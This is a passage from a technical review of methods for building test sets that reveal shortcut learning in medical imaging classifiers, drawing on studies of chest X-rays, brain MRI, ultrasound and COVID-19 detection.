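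The study used three datasets. The task was to detect heart failure in the first, which covered 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, and pneumonia in the other two, the large public collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. When the characteristic was sex, the skew sharply lowered the AUC in all three.

| Dataset and task | Size of balanced test set | AUC after unskewed training | AUC after training skewed by sex |
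|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients, heart failure | 111 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The smallest dataset gave less clear results for other characteristics. Skew by body mass index or race significantly lowered the AUC for heart failure, but skew by age (p = 0.20) or pacemaker (p = 0.70) did not. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, and Jabbour and colleagues note the small number of positive cases and the wide error bars. The test was too small to rule out pacemakers as a shortcut.

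They also scored the models' outputs against the characteristic itself, as if the models had been built to detect it. On a balanced set, a model that uses only signs of heart failure should separate men from women hardly better than chance. One model trained on sex-skewed data had an AUC of 0.59 for heart failure and 0.92 for sex. To reduce the reliance on sex, the researchers trained the network on a related task without the skew, froze its features and retrained only the last layer on the skewed data. The AUC for heart failure rose to 0.73, but the AUC for sex was still 0.84. The heart failure AUC alone would not have shown how closely the outputs still followed sex.

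A perfect match between sex and diagnosis is an extreme condition. Two of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis are missing from the training data, so the model cannot learn from the labels to separate the disease from the patient's sex. These experiments show that networks can use sex as a shortcut, but they do not measure how often networks do so in ordinary data.

### What reversal adds

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* used a slightly milder skew and kept the model the same while changing the test set. Its networks learned to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert. The training images were split evenly by diagnosis and by sex, but 95% showed either one sex with an effusion or the other sex without one. The researchers then tested the networks on the original test set, a balanced one, and an inverted one in which 95% of images came from the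 two combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training.

A standard network's AUC was 0.79 on the original set, 0.79 on the balanced set and 0.46 on the inverted set. A network trained more often on the rare images had AUCs of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84 on the same sets.

The original and balanced sets gave the same result probably because sex and effusion were already almost uncorrelated in the original set. Jabbour and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.01 between them in CheXpert. The score of 0.79 on the balanced set is suspicious only when compared with the other network's 0.88. A score below 0.5 on the inverted set is suspicious by itself. Weak signs of disease could bring a model down to chance but not reliably below it, so something in the images must have been pushing its scores in the wrong direction.

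To see why the three sets can give such different results, it helps to split the AUC into four comparisons:

AUC = *d*₁*h*₁·AUC₁₁ + *d*₁*h*₀·AUC₁₀ + *d*₀*h*₁·AUC₀₁ + *d*₀*h*₀·AUC₀₀

Here *d*₁ is the share of diseased patients with the cue and *d*₀ the share without it, while *h*₁ and *h*₀ are the same shares for healthy patients. AUC₁₀, for example, compares diseased patients who have the cue with healthy patients who don't. The four AUCs depend on the model, but the test's designers choose the weights. An ordinary test puts most of the weight on AUC₁₀, where the cue helps the model, while a reversed test puts most of it on AUC₀₁, where the cue misleads the model.

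A model that uses real signs of disease but adds a fixed amount to the score when the cue is present will have a normal AUC₁₁ and AUC₀₀, because the amount is added to every score in AUC₁₁ and to none in AUC₀₀. Checking the AUC separately within each hospital or each sex will therefore expose a model that uses only the cue, but can miss one that uses both the cue and signs of disease.

The effusion results are an example. If both sexes and both diagnoses were equally common in the balanced and inverted sets, the standard network's scores of 0.79 and 0.46 require an average AUC within one sex of at least about 0.87, the value when AUC₁₀ is at its maximum of 1. This is almost the same as the 0.88 of the network with the better training, so testing men and women separately would have revealed little of the problem.

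The size of the drop is specific to this experiment. The networks had to predict the patient's sex as a second task, which encourages them to encode it, and few hospitals would train a diagnostic model that way. The researchers defend the 95% skew by citing a widely used COVID-19 collection in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source. They also found that remedies made less difference when the skew was moderate. The standard network's AUCs were 0.99, 0.92 and 0.74 on retinal scans with an artificial cue inserted, so the inverted test set again revealed the most.

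### Dementia scans from Paris hospitals

In these chest X-ray studies, the researchers created the skew themselves. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) found a skew that had arisen in routine care. Its scans came from a data warehouse covering 39 hospitals in the Paris area, and the researchers identified patients by the diagnostic codes in their records. The suspected cues were image quality and the use of a contrast agent, which doctors inject to make some abnormalities stand out. Doctors decide whether to inject it based on what they suspect, so its use can easily become linked to the diagnosis.

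The two cues had inflated balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. After the researchers removed the imbalances, they described performance as "very poor", and it was considerably lower than on research scans. Diagnostic codes are a rough guide to who has dementia, so wrong labels may also have lowered the score. But label errors alone would not explain why accuracy was so much higher when the cues were available.

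*Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images* (2021), a study of the same warehouse, found that the information stored with each scan did not reliably show whether contrast agent had been injected. The researchers therefore labelled scans by hand and trained a model to detect it from the image.

Errors in the record of the cue weaken a reversed test. Suppose the designers build a set in which 95% of cases are recorded as having the reversed combination of cue and label, but the record is wrong for one scan in ten. The true share is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A model that relies on the cue will do better on this set than it would if the record were accurate, so the designers will underestimate the shortcut.

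### Sex and race in Alzheimer's scans

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, built reversed sets from brain scans in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study. They first confirmed that networks could recognise a person's sex from the scan, with F1 scores (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct) between 0.87 and 0.93. They then trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In the baseline data, each combination of sex and diagnosis was about as common in training as in testing. In the biased data, the combinations that were common in training were rare in testing, and vice versa. The share of people with Alzheimer's disease stayed the same, so a change in prevalence can't explain the results.

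Performance dropped significantly in both of the sex-biased datasets, and more for people with Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people. It generally rose for the combinations that had been common in training and fell for those that had been rare, as it would if the model used a shortcut. The design is a little less controlled than that of Jabbour and colleagues, who gave both models the same test. Here the mix of test cases changed along with the training data, so some of the drop in overall scores could come from a harder mix of patients.

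The drop was smaller in the race-biased dataset, but that is poor evidence that race is a weaker cue. The ADNI scans for the race experiment came from 658 White and 85 Black people. Achara and colleagues could not make the reversal as severe as it was for sex, and they had too few Black participants to build a second race-biased dataset. When they tested whether networks could recognise race, the test set included 17 Black participants. A sensitivity of 0.80 measured on 17 patients would have a margin of error of 0.19, and the margin here would be wider because not all 17 had Alzheimer's disease.

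They also looked for the shortcut by ranking brain regions according to their influence on each network. They subtracted the baseline network's ranking from that of the biased network, and also from that of a network trained to recognise sex or race. The two sets of differences had correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 for sex, and of 0.32 and 0.08 for race. However, subtracting the same ranking from both produces a correlation of about 0.5 even between unrelated rankings. A permutation test that allowed for this found a significant relationship in three of the six comparisons.

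### Cues that nobody recorded

Designers can't sort images by a cue that isn't in their records. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* requires that such records be available, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration expects results for subsets of patients before it approves a product. But hospitals record what they need for treatment and billing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that evaluation by recorded categories misses properties of the image signal that aren't in the clinical logs.

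Listing more subgroups in advance helps only with those that somebody thinks of, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group test images of one class by the network's internal features, then picked out groups with very different error rates. Among images of collapsed lungs, a drain appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. A person comparing the two groups could have noticed this difference without already suspecting drains. In limb X-rays, the same search barely separated images with metal hardware from those without, as hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. Yet the network was much better at detecting hardware than joint degeneration, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.76.

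*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* raises a more general objection to clustering, that training encourages networks to discard variation that doesn't help them predict the label. This is a serious problem for finding images that are merely noisy or blurred, but less so for finding shortcuts, because a cue that influences the prediction must change the features. The change may still be too small or too spread out to form a separate cluster.

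### Matching one variable can unbalance another

Balancing a test set on one cue can also link the label to another cue. Suppose hospital A has 800 diseased and 200 healthy patients, hospital B has 200 diseased and 800 healthy, and B's patients are generally older. The table shows how many are over 75.

| | Diseased, A | Diseased, B | Healthy, A | Healthy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
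| Over 75 | 400 (50%) | 180 (90%) | 60 (30%) | 520 (65%) |
| Balanced set | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Over 75 in the balanced set | 100 | 180 | 60 | 130 |

In the full data, 580 of the 1,000 diseased patients and 580 of the 1,000 healthy ones are over 75, so a model that used only age would have an AUC of 0.50. In the balanced set, 70% of the diseased patients are over 75, compared with 47.5% of the healthy ones, and the same model has an AUC of 0.61. A designer who checked only that the hospitals were balanced would miss this shortcut. The diseased patients were older at each hospital in the full data too, but most of them came from the hospital with younger patients, which hid the difference.

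The Paris scans pose a similar problem. The quality control study found that contrast agent strongly affects image quality, so selecting scans by either one will tend to change the other. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, criticises the usual practice of treating age, race and imaging features as independent.

Balancing a test set on several variables together takes many patients, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of cells, or combinations of values. Jabbour and colleagues chose their 111 test patients so that heart failure was uncorrelated with any of five characteristics. Those characteristics and the diagnosis define 64 cells, which leaves fewer than two patients per cell on average. The set could be balanced on each characteristic separately, but it was far too small to check combinations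 such as older women with pacemakers.

A statistical model can use all the cases and estimate the effect of each variable with the others held constant, but this requires assuming how the variables combine. In the mammography study, which used this approach, the imaging model more often missed abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

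## Test sets made by editing images

Test designers who match patients on several variables at once soon run out of suitable patients in a hospital's records. They can instead edit one thing in an image and compare the model's answers before and after. Both versions come from the same patient, so age, sex, hospital and severity of disease stay the same. Editing can also supply combinations that are rare in the records, such as a chest drain in a patient with healthy lungs.

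Test sets made by editing photographs include ImageNet-C, which adds blur and noise, and texture-shape conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The four main ways to edit medical images are inserting a cue, masking part of the image, adding noise or scanner artefacts, and generating a version with one attribute changed. The table shows what to expect from each.

| Edit | Model that uses the intended solution | Model that uses a shortcut |
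|---|---|---|
| Insert the suspected cue | same answer | answer moves towards the diagnosis that the cue accompanied in training |
| Mask the region that shows the disease | AUC falls to about 0.5 | AUC stays high if the cue lies elsewhere |
| Mask everything else | AUC stays high | AUC falls if the cue lies elsewhere |
| Add noise or an artefact | same answer until the signs of disease disappear | answer moves towards the diagnosis that the artefact accompanied in training |
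| Generate a version with one attribute changed | answer changes only if the attribute is evidence of disease | answer changes with the cue |

### Comparing paired answers

Suppose the designers draw a chest drain into the X-rays of 200 patients without a collapsed lung and run the model on both the original and edited images.

| | Correct with drain | Wrong with drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
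| Correct without drain | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Wrong without drain | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Specificity falls from 90% to 78%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a fall, using only the patients whose result changed. If the drain made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the 36 changes should split roughly evenly. With *b* changes from correct to wrong and *c* from wrong to correct, the test statistic is

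χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 6)² / 36 = 16.

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 30 to 6 occurs by chance less than once in 10,000. When only a few results change, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly, as for coin tosses.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 12-point fall has a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points, compared with 7.1 points if the two results had come from separate groups of 200 patients.

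The designers should run McNemar's test separately for diseased and healthy patients. If an edit changed the model's answer from "no" to "yes" for 30 healthy and 30 diseased patients, the pooled statistic would be zero, because 30 answers became wrong and 30 became right. The test also doesn't count changes in the model's score that stay on one side of the cutoff, so the average change in score is worth reporting.

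### Inserting a cue

The two studies below inserted a cue into both the training and test images. This tests whether a certain kind of network will learn the cue as a shortcut when it is available. Inserting the cue only into the test images would instead test a particular finished model.

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, trained networks to find lung masses in chest X-rays and CT scans. They added a cue, such as a small text tag, to a chosen share of the diseased training images, from none to all. In other experiments the cue was slight smoothing, or noise too faint to see. For the out-of-distribution test, they added the cue to every healthy image instead of the diseased ones. This completely reverses the link between cue and disease, so a model that follows only the cue should have an AUC of 0.

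On CT scans, as the link between tag and disease in training grew stronger, the AUC on the reversed set fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. For networks pretrained on radiology images, it fell to 0.22. With smoothing as the cue, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for the ImageNet networks and from 0.83 to 0.60 for the radiology networks. On chest X-rays, the AUC on an ordinary i.i.d. test rose as the shortcut grew stronger, so that test would have favoured the worst models.

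Juodelyte and colleagues found that networks without pretraining seemed immune to the cues in X-rays because they tended to classify every patient as healthy. On the CT data, where half the images showed disease, these networks deteriorated about as much as those pretrained on ImageNet. A stable result is therefore evidence of the intended solution only if the model also does well on unedited images.

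Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared three kinds of test set. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on 2,914 CheXpert X-rays. In the main comparison, they inserted a cue that matched the diagnosis perfectly in training. The cue was either noise across the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place. The first test set had the cue equally often in both classes, the second had no cue, and the third consisted of 1,000 X-rays from another institution, also without the cue. The table gives the AUCs.

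| Test set | Trained without a cue | Trained with noise | Trained with fixed square | Trained with random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue equally common in both classes | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| No cue | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Another institution | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

As in the chest drain example, a test without the cue would have largely missed the shortcut in the last column. The network trained with random squares had learned signs of disease, and on X-rays without squares its AUC was only 0.05 lower than that of the network trained without a cue. But it made little use of those signs when squares were available. In the balanced set, it detected nearly every collapsed lung with a square and almost none without one. The network trained with noise did no better than chance on any of the three sets, so it had apparently learned little besides the noise.

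Models relied less on the cue when it was less reliable in training. Boland and colleagues measured the difference in sensitivity between diseased patients with and without the cue. When they reduced the cue's link with the diagnosis from 100% to 75%, the difference fell from 0.99 to 0.20 for the random square and from 1.00 to 0.45 for noise. They proposed using a second network, trained on a small sample without the cue, to guide the first. This raised the AUCs on the balanced set to between 0.69 and 0.76, even when the cue matched the diagnosis perfectly in training.

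In a parallel experiment on skin lesions, testing on images from another source barely revealed the shortcut. The network trained with noise had an AUC of 0.50 on clean images from the original collection. On the other collection, its AUC was 0.65, close to the 0.68 of the network trained without a cue. Only 138 test images came from that collection, so these two AUCs each have a margin of error of about 0.09.

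Boland and colleagues compared methods with paired t-tests across five training runs that shared one test set. A significant result is evidence that a difference would recur if the networks were retrained, but not that it would recur in other patients. McNemar's test on one network can provide evidence about other patients, but not about retrained networks.

### Masking part of the image

Designers build a masked test by outlining the region that shows the disease and blanking out either that region or everything else. They can run an existing model on the masked images to see which part of the image it uses. They can also train a new model on masked images, but a high AUC then shows only that the remaining pixels contain a usable cue, not that a model trained on whole images relies on it.

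In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) edited 93,203 chest X-rays. In some versions they removed the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangular box around them, and in others they kept only the outlined lungs or only the box. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole box removed still had AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple classifier given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the masked images contained more information than that classifier got from these three variables.

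The results from the networks trained on whole images are better evidence of a shortcut. For every disease, these networks did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays that showed only the outlined lungs. On the lungs-only X-rays, some AUCs, including those for effusion and pneumonia, were near or below 0.5.

The masks may have left signs of disease visible, which would explain the result without a shortcut. For example, fluid collects around the lungs, and an enlarged heart can be seen even when the lungs are masked. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read masked X-rays. In the images without lungs, the resident identified 2 of the 35 conditions that were present, one of them an enlarged heart. This makes a shortcut more likely, although a network may detect real signs that a doctor overlooks.

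Another possibility is that a pair of lungs on a black background is too unlike the training images. Results improved considerably when the networks could see the whole box, but the box restores three things at once: tissue at the edge of the lungs, any accidental cues between them, and a more natural appearance.

The results on X-rays from another collection are also ambiguous. Networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 there, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. The low scores may be due to the networks' reliance on cues peculiar to the first collection, or to the new X-rays being unmasked and showing lungs, which were absent from the training images. Sourget and colleagues compared the AUCs using the DeLong test, which accounts for both results coming from the same patients, as McNemar's test does for yes-or-no answers.

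The same study shows that a mask can become a cue. Its second task was to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors examine the optic disc. Networks trained and tested on whole photographs had an AUC of 0.68. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc removed, 0.44 with the box around it removed and 0.78 with only the disc visible, roughly as expected if the networks relied on the disc to detect glaucoma. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one class only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was evidently sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

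When the disc is hidden, using a box of the same size for every patient would keep the mask from revealing the disc's size. A fixed box doesn't help when the disc is left visible, because its size can still be seen. Skull-stripping, the routine removal of everything outside the brain from a scan, likewise leaves the brain's outline visible.

### Adding noise and scanner artefacts

Noise and scanner artefacts usually affect the whole image, so test designers can't isolate them with a mask. Adding an artefact to every test image shows whether the model is robust to it, but a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the artefact may have hidden the disease. A shortcut test needs an artefact that resembles the suspected cue. For example, a model may associate grain with dementia because its grainy training scans came from a hospital with many dementia patients. If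 so, adding similar grain to scans from other hospitals should raise its dementia scores for people with and without dementia.

*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) applied seven simulated artefacts to brain scans of 95 patients in Nigeria with glioma, a type of brain tumour. With four MRI scans per patient and five settings per artefact, this produced 13,300 altered scans.

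They created three of the artefacts in k-space, the set of spatial frequencies that an MRI scanner records before a computer turns them into an image. Weakening every third line of k-space produces ghosting, in which displaced copies of the head appear. Two very strong points produce stripes across the image, and cutting off high frequencies blurs fine detail and produces ripples near sharp edges. The other four artefacts alter the image directly: blur, uneven brightness, changed contrast and noise. For noise, a point with brightness *I* becomes

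√((*I* + σε₁)² + (σε₂)²),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are random numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength. The formula has two random terms because the MRI signal has two components and the image shows their combined size. As a result, the noise brightens dark areas and does not average out to zero.

The researchers passed the clean and altered scans through five foundation models with frozen weights and compared the features. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). If each row of *X* and *Y* contains the features of one scan before and after the edit, with the average of every column subtracted, then

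CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value near 1 means that scans with similar features before the edit still have similar features afterwards.

3DINO, pretrained on MRI, CT and PET scans of many organs, was the most stable model. BrainIAC, pretrained only on brain MRI, was the most sensitive, and its CKA approached zero for the k-space artefacts. NeuroVFM, pretrained on 5.24 million brain scans, was stable under blur and ghosting but not stripes. The models differ in architecture, training method and data, so the comparison can't show which of these made 3DINO more stable.

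Results on real scans give some support to the simulations. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI Foundation Models* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) tested how well a classifier trained on frozen features could recognise the type of MRI scan in a new dataset. Compared with an untrained network, balanced accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points with 3DINO, 6 with BrainFM and 1 with BrainIAC. The models ranked in the same order under simulated artefacts, but three models would match a given order by chance one time in six.

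A high CKA doesn't rule out a shortcut. Suppose adding an artefact shifts one feature by the same amount in every scan. CKA subtracts each feature's average, which removes the shift, so the CKA is exactly 1. But if only the diseased patients' scans have the artefact, a classifier can use that feature to separate them from the healthy patients' scans. Mielcarz and colleagues acknowledge that CKA doesn't detect such shifts. In their two-dimensional map of NeuroVFM's features, scans clustered by artefact.

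The study tested a separate model that outlines brain tissue and tumours, but it did not test diagnoses. It compared the model's outlines on clean and altered scans using the Dice score, which is twice the area (or volume) shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. The score fell from 0.79 with the mildest ghosting to 0.69 with the strongest. Ghosting hardly changed the features of 3DINO and NeuroVFM, so sensitivity to an artefact has to be measured for each model. The researchers chose the strengths of the artefacts by eye, so the settings don't correspond to known levels of image quality in hospitals.

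### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a patient's scan would have looked if one attribute had been different, for example if a doctor had not inserted a chest drain. Removing a drain realistically means filling in the tissue behind it, which generally requires a generative model. Many of these are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in small steps. Test designers specify the change, generate the new image, and have radiologists confirm that the diagnosis still applies. They then compare the diagnostic model's predictions on the original and edited images.

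Sourget and colleagues describe two image-editing methods. Weng and colleagues guide a diffusion model with an automatically generated mask of the area to change. RadEdit, by Pérez-García and colleagues, uses a text instruction and two masks, one for the area to change and one for the area to preserve.

It matters which area of the image an edit must preserve, because a generator can also learn accidental correlations. If most drains in its training data appear with a collapsed lung, it may add signs of a collapsed lung whenever it adds a drain. A diagnostic model that correctly relied on those signs, not the drain, would then change its answer, and the designers would mistake the change for evidence of a shortcut.

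Masks help less with age or sex, which affect the whole body. Making a brain scan look ten years older would mean shrinking the brain in the image, but Alzheimer's disease also shrinks the brain. It would be unclear whether the original diagnosis still applied, so the test would no longer have a well-defined intended solution.

In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) tested a more limited change. They trained a model to outline organs in fetal ultrasound images, which often contain text and calipers (marks the operator places to measure an organ). They then removed the text and calipers from the test images and filled in the gaps. The Dice score, which here measures agreement with a doctor's outline, fell for all four views.

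| View | With text and calipers | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Fetal abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| Fetal femur | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| Mother's cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% |

The organs had not changed, so a model that relied only on anatomy should have kept the same score unless the filling-in had damaged the image.

Fully synthetic scans avoid some of this uncertainty because their designers know exactly what changed. Boland and colleagues also used SimBA, a collection of artificial brain MRI scans with one programmed deformation for the disease and another for the cue. Both deformations change the shape of the brain, so the cue is much harder to notice than a square. The difference in sensitivity between patients with and without the cue was significantly larger for a network trained on scans with the cue than for one trained on scans without it. These results may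 not carry over to real brains and scanners.

### Traces of the edit

The main objection to all these tests is that the model may react to the editing rather than the cue. A drawn drain may have sharper edges than a real one, and filled-in tissue may be unnaturally smooth. This is less of a problem when the training images contain the same inserted cue, because the network has then learned the traces of editing as part of the cue. But the results are then less certain to apply to real tags and drains.

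One control is to test a model that could not have learned the shortcut. Boland and colleagues' networks trained without a cue show how much the noise alone lowered performance. Adding noise to the test images lowered their AUC from 0.75 to 0.71 for X-rays and from 0.81 to 0.75 for skin lesions. For skin lesions, their sensitivity also differed by 0.41 between images with and without noise, compared with 1.00 for the networks trained with noise. Without this control, a difference as large as 0.41 would have looked like evidence of a shortcut.

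A finished model often has no such counterpart, but the designers can edit an irrelevant region of equal size. In the example of the 200 X-rays, they could use the same software to erase and redraw a strip of tissue as long and wide as the drain, in a place without signs of disease. Suppose the model gives a false alarm for 44 patients with the drain and 19 with the redrawn strip, including 17 with both. Then 27 have a false alarm only with the drain and 2 only with the strip, so McNemar's statistic is (27 − 2)² / (27 + 2) = 21.6. Comparing the two edited versions removes the effects they share. A model may be more sensitive to changes in some parts of the image than in others, so the designers should try several positions for the strip.

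When an edit affects the whole image, test designers can alter both classes so that traces of editing don't distinguish them. Juodelyte and colleagues added one level of noise to the X-rays of diseased patients and another to those of healthy patients, then swapped the levels in the test. The AUC fell less than when only one class had added noise, so part of the larger fall may have come from detecting that an image had been altered at all. Juodelyte and colleagues attribute the difference to two levels of noise being harder to tell apart than noise and no noise. If so, the control weakened the cue as well as removing the trace. With a generative model, the equivalent control is to regenerate the image without changing any attribute.

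The most convincing control is a pair of unedited images. Lin and colleagues found such pairs in 110 ultrasound videos in which the operator froze the picture, then added text and calipers. The anatomy in the first and last frames was identical, yet for a model trained on images with these marks, the average Dice score between its outlines of the two frames ranged from 82% for the cervix to 95% for the abdomen. For a model trained on images without the marks, it ranged from 95% to 99%. Filling-in could not have caused the first model's instability, because none of the test frames had been filled in. Such pairs are hard to find for chest drains, because X-rays taken before and after a drain is inserted will often differ in the disease as well as the drain.

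## Test sets from other hospitals

Designers can avoid traces of editing by using an external test set, which consists of real images from a hospital or cohort that supplied no training data. This is the most common out-of-distribution test in medicine, and it doesn't require designers to record a cue or even suspect one.

If a model's accuracy falls on an external set, its i.i.d. score overstated how well it would work for that hospital's patients. The fall alone doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because a new hospital usually differs from the old one in its machines, patients, disease prevalence and labels. A stable score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals.

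### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used chest X-rays from three American sources to test whether neural networks for radiology work on external data. They knew of no earlier study that had done this.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
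| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

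The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They held back 20% of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana X-rays only as an external test set. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
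| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

AUC fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between an i.i.d. test and an external one. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse at the other's hospital, and the network trained on both did worse in Indiana. The other two comparisons also involved Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia. The NIH network's AUC there was 0.725, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.644 to 0.807, which is wide enough that the test could easily have missed a real fall.

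The pooled AUC of 0.931 is higher than the same network's AUC at either hospital alone. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia prevalence reached 0.861 on the pooled test. About three-quarters of the diseased-healthy pairs in that test consist of a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy patient from NIH. The published scores imply that the network ranked at least 97% of these pairs correctly, compared with 81% of pairs within Mount Sinai and 73% within NIH.

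The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in AUC, from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana, because the pooled test had inflated its score. But it still had the highest AUC in Indiana, so a developer choosing between the three networks should compare their external scores rather than the sizes of their drops.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the hospital. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right were especially informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

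To find out whether networks exploit this information when diagnosing pneumonia, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the distribution of cases between the hospitals changed. The hospital-only rule in the table shows how much a model could gain from recognising only the hospital.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC of hospital-only rule | Network's AUC, pooled test | Network's AUC, Indiana |
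|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on the pooled test and worse in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original fall in performance, because the hospitals, the number of images and the overall prevalence stayed the same. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the rise on the pooled test, because the confidence intervals for the best and worst Indiana results (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap considerably.

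### COVID-19 and shortcuts that work at both hospitals

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this practice in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from a collection of COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with the 112,120 NIH X-rays. Their second was meant to be fairer because both classes came from the same region of Spain. It combined 1,596 X-rays from a collection of COVID-19 cases at several hospitals with 96,270 from a single hospital in Valencia.

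DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and used the other as the external test. In both cases, the average AUC was above 0.99 on the i.i.d. test but fell on the external test, to 0.76 and 0.70. Taking both classes from one region did not prevent the drop.

They confirmed one of the shortcuts by editing X-rays. When they replaced the left-right marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect (p = 0.005). In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

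DeGrave and colleagues warn that even the remaining external accuracy may depend partly on shortcuts. A shortcut still works in an external test only if the network can recognise the cue in the new images and the cue still accompanies the disease. In their datasets, the patient's position met both conditions, but the direction of the X-ray beam met only the first. The beam entered from the front in 40% of X-rays from the negative source and 26% from the positive source in the first dataset, compared with 5% and 58% in the Spanish one. The cue would therefore have misled a network that learned it from one dataset and was tested on the other.

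The researchers conclude that signs of disease accounted for a minority of the networks' performance. That conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the accuracy on the external test sets came from shared shortcuts.

Chest drains pose the same problem on a larger scale, because they accompany collapsed lungs at every hospital. Zech and colleagues note that a model relying on a cue like this may do well at new hospitals but still have little clinical use. An external test set therefore exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the disease changes between hospitals.

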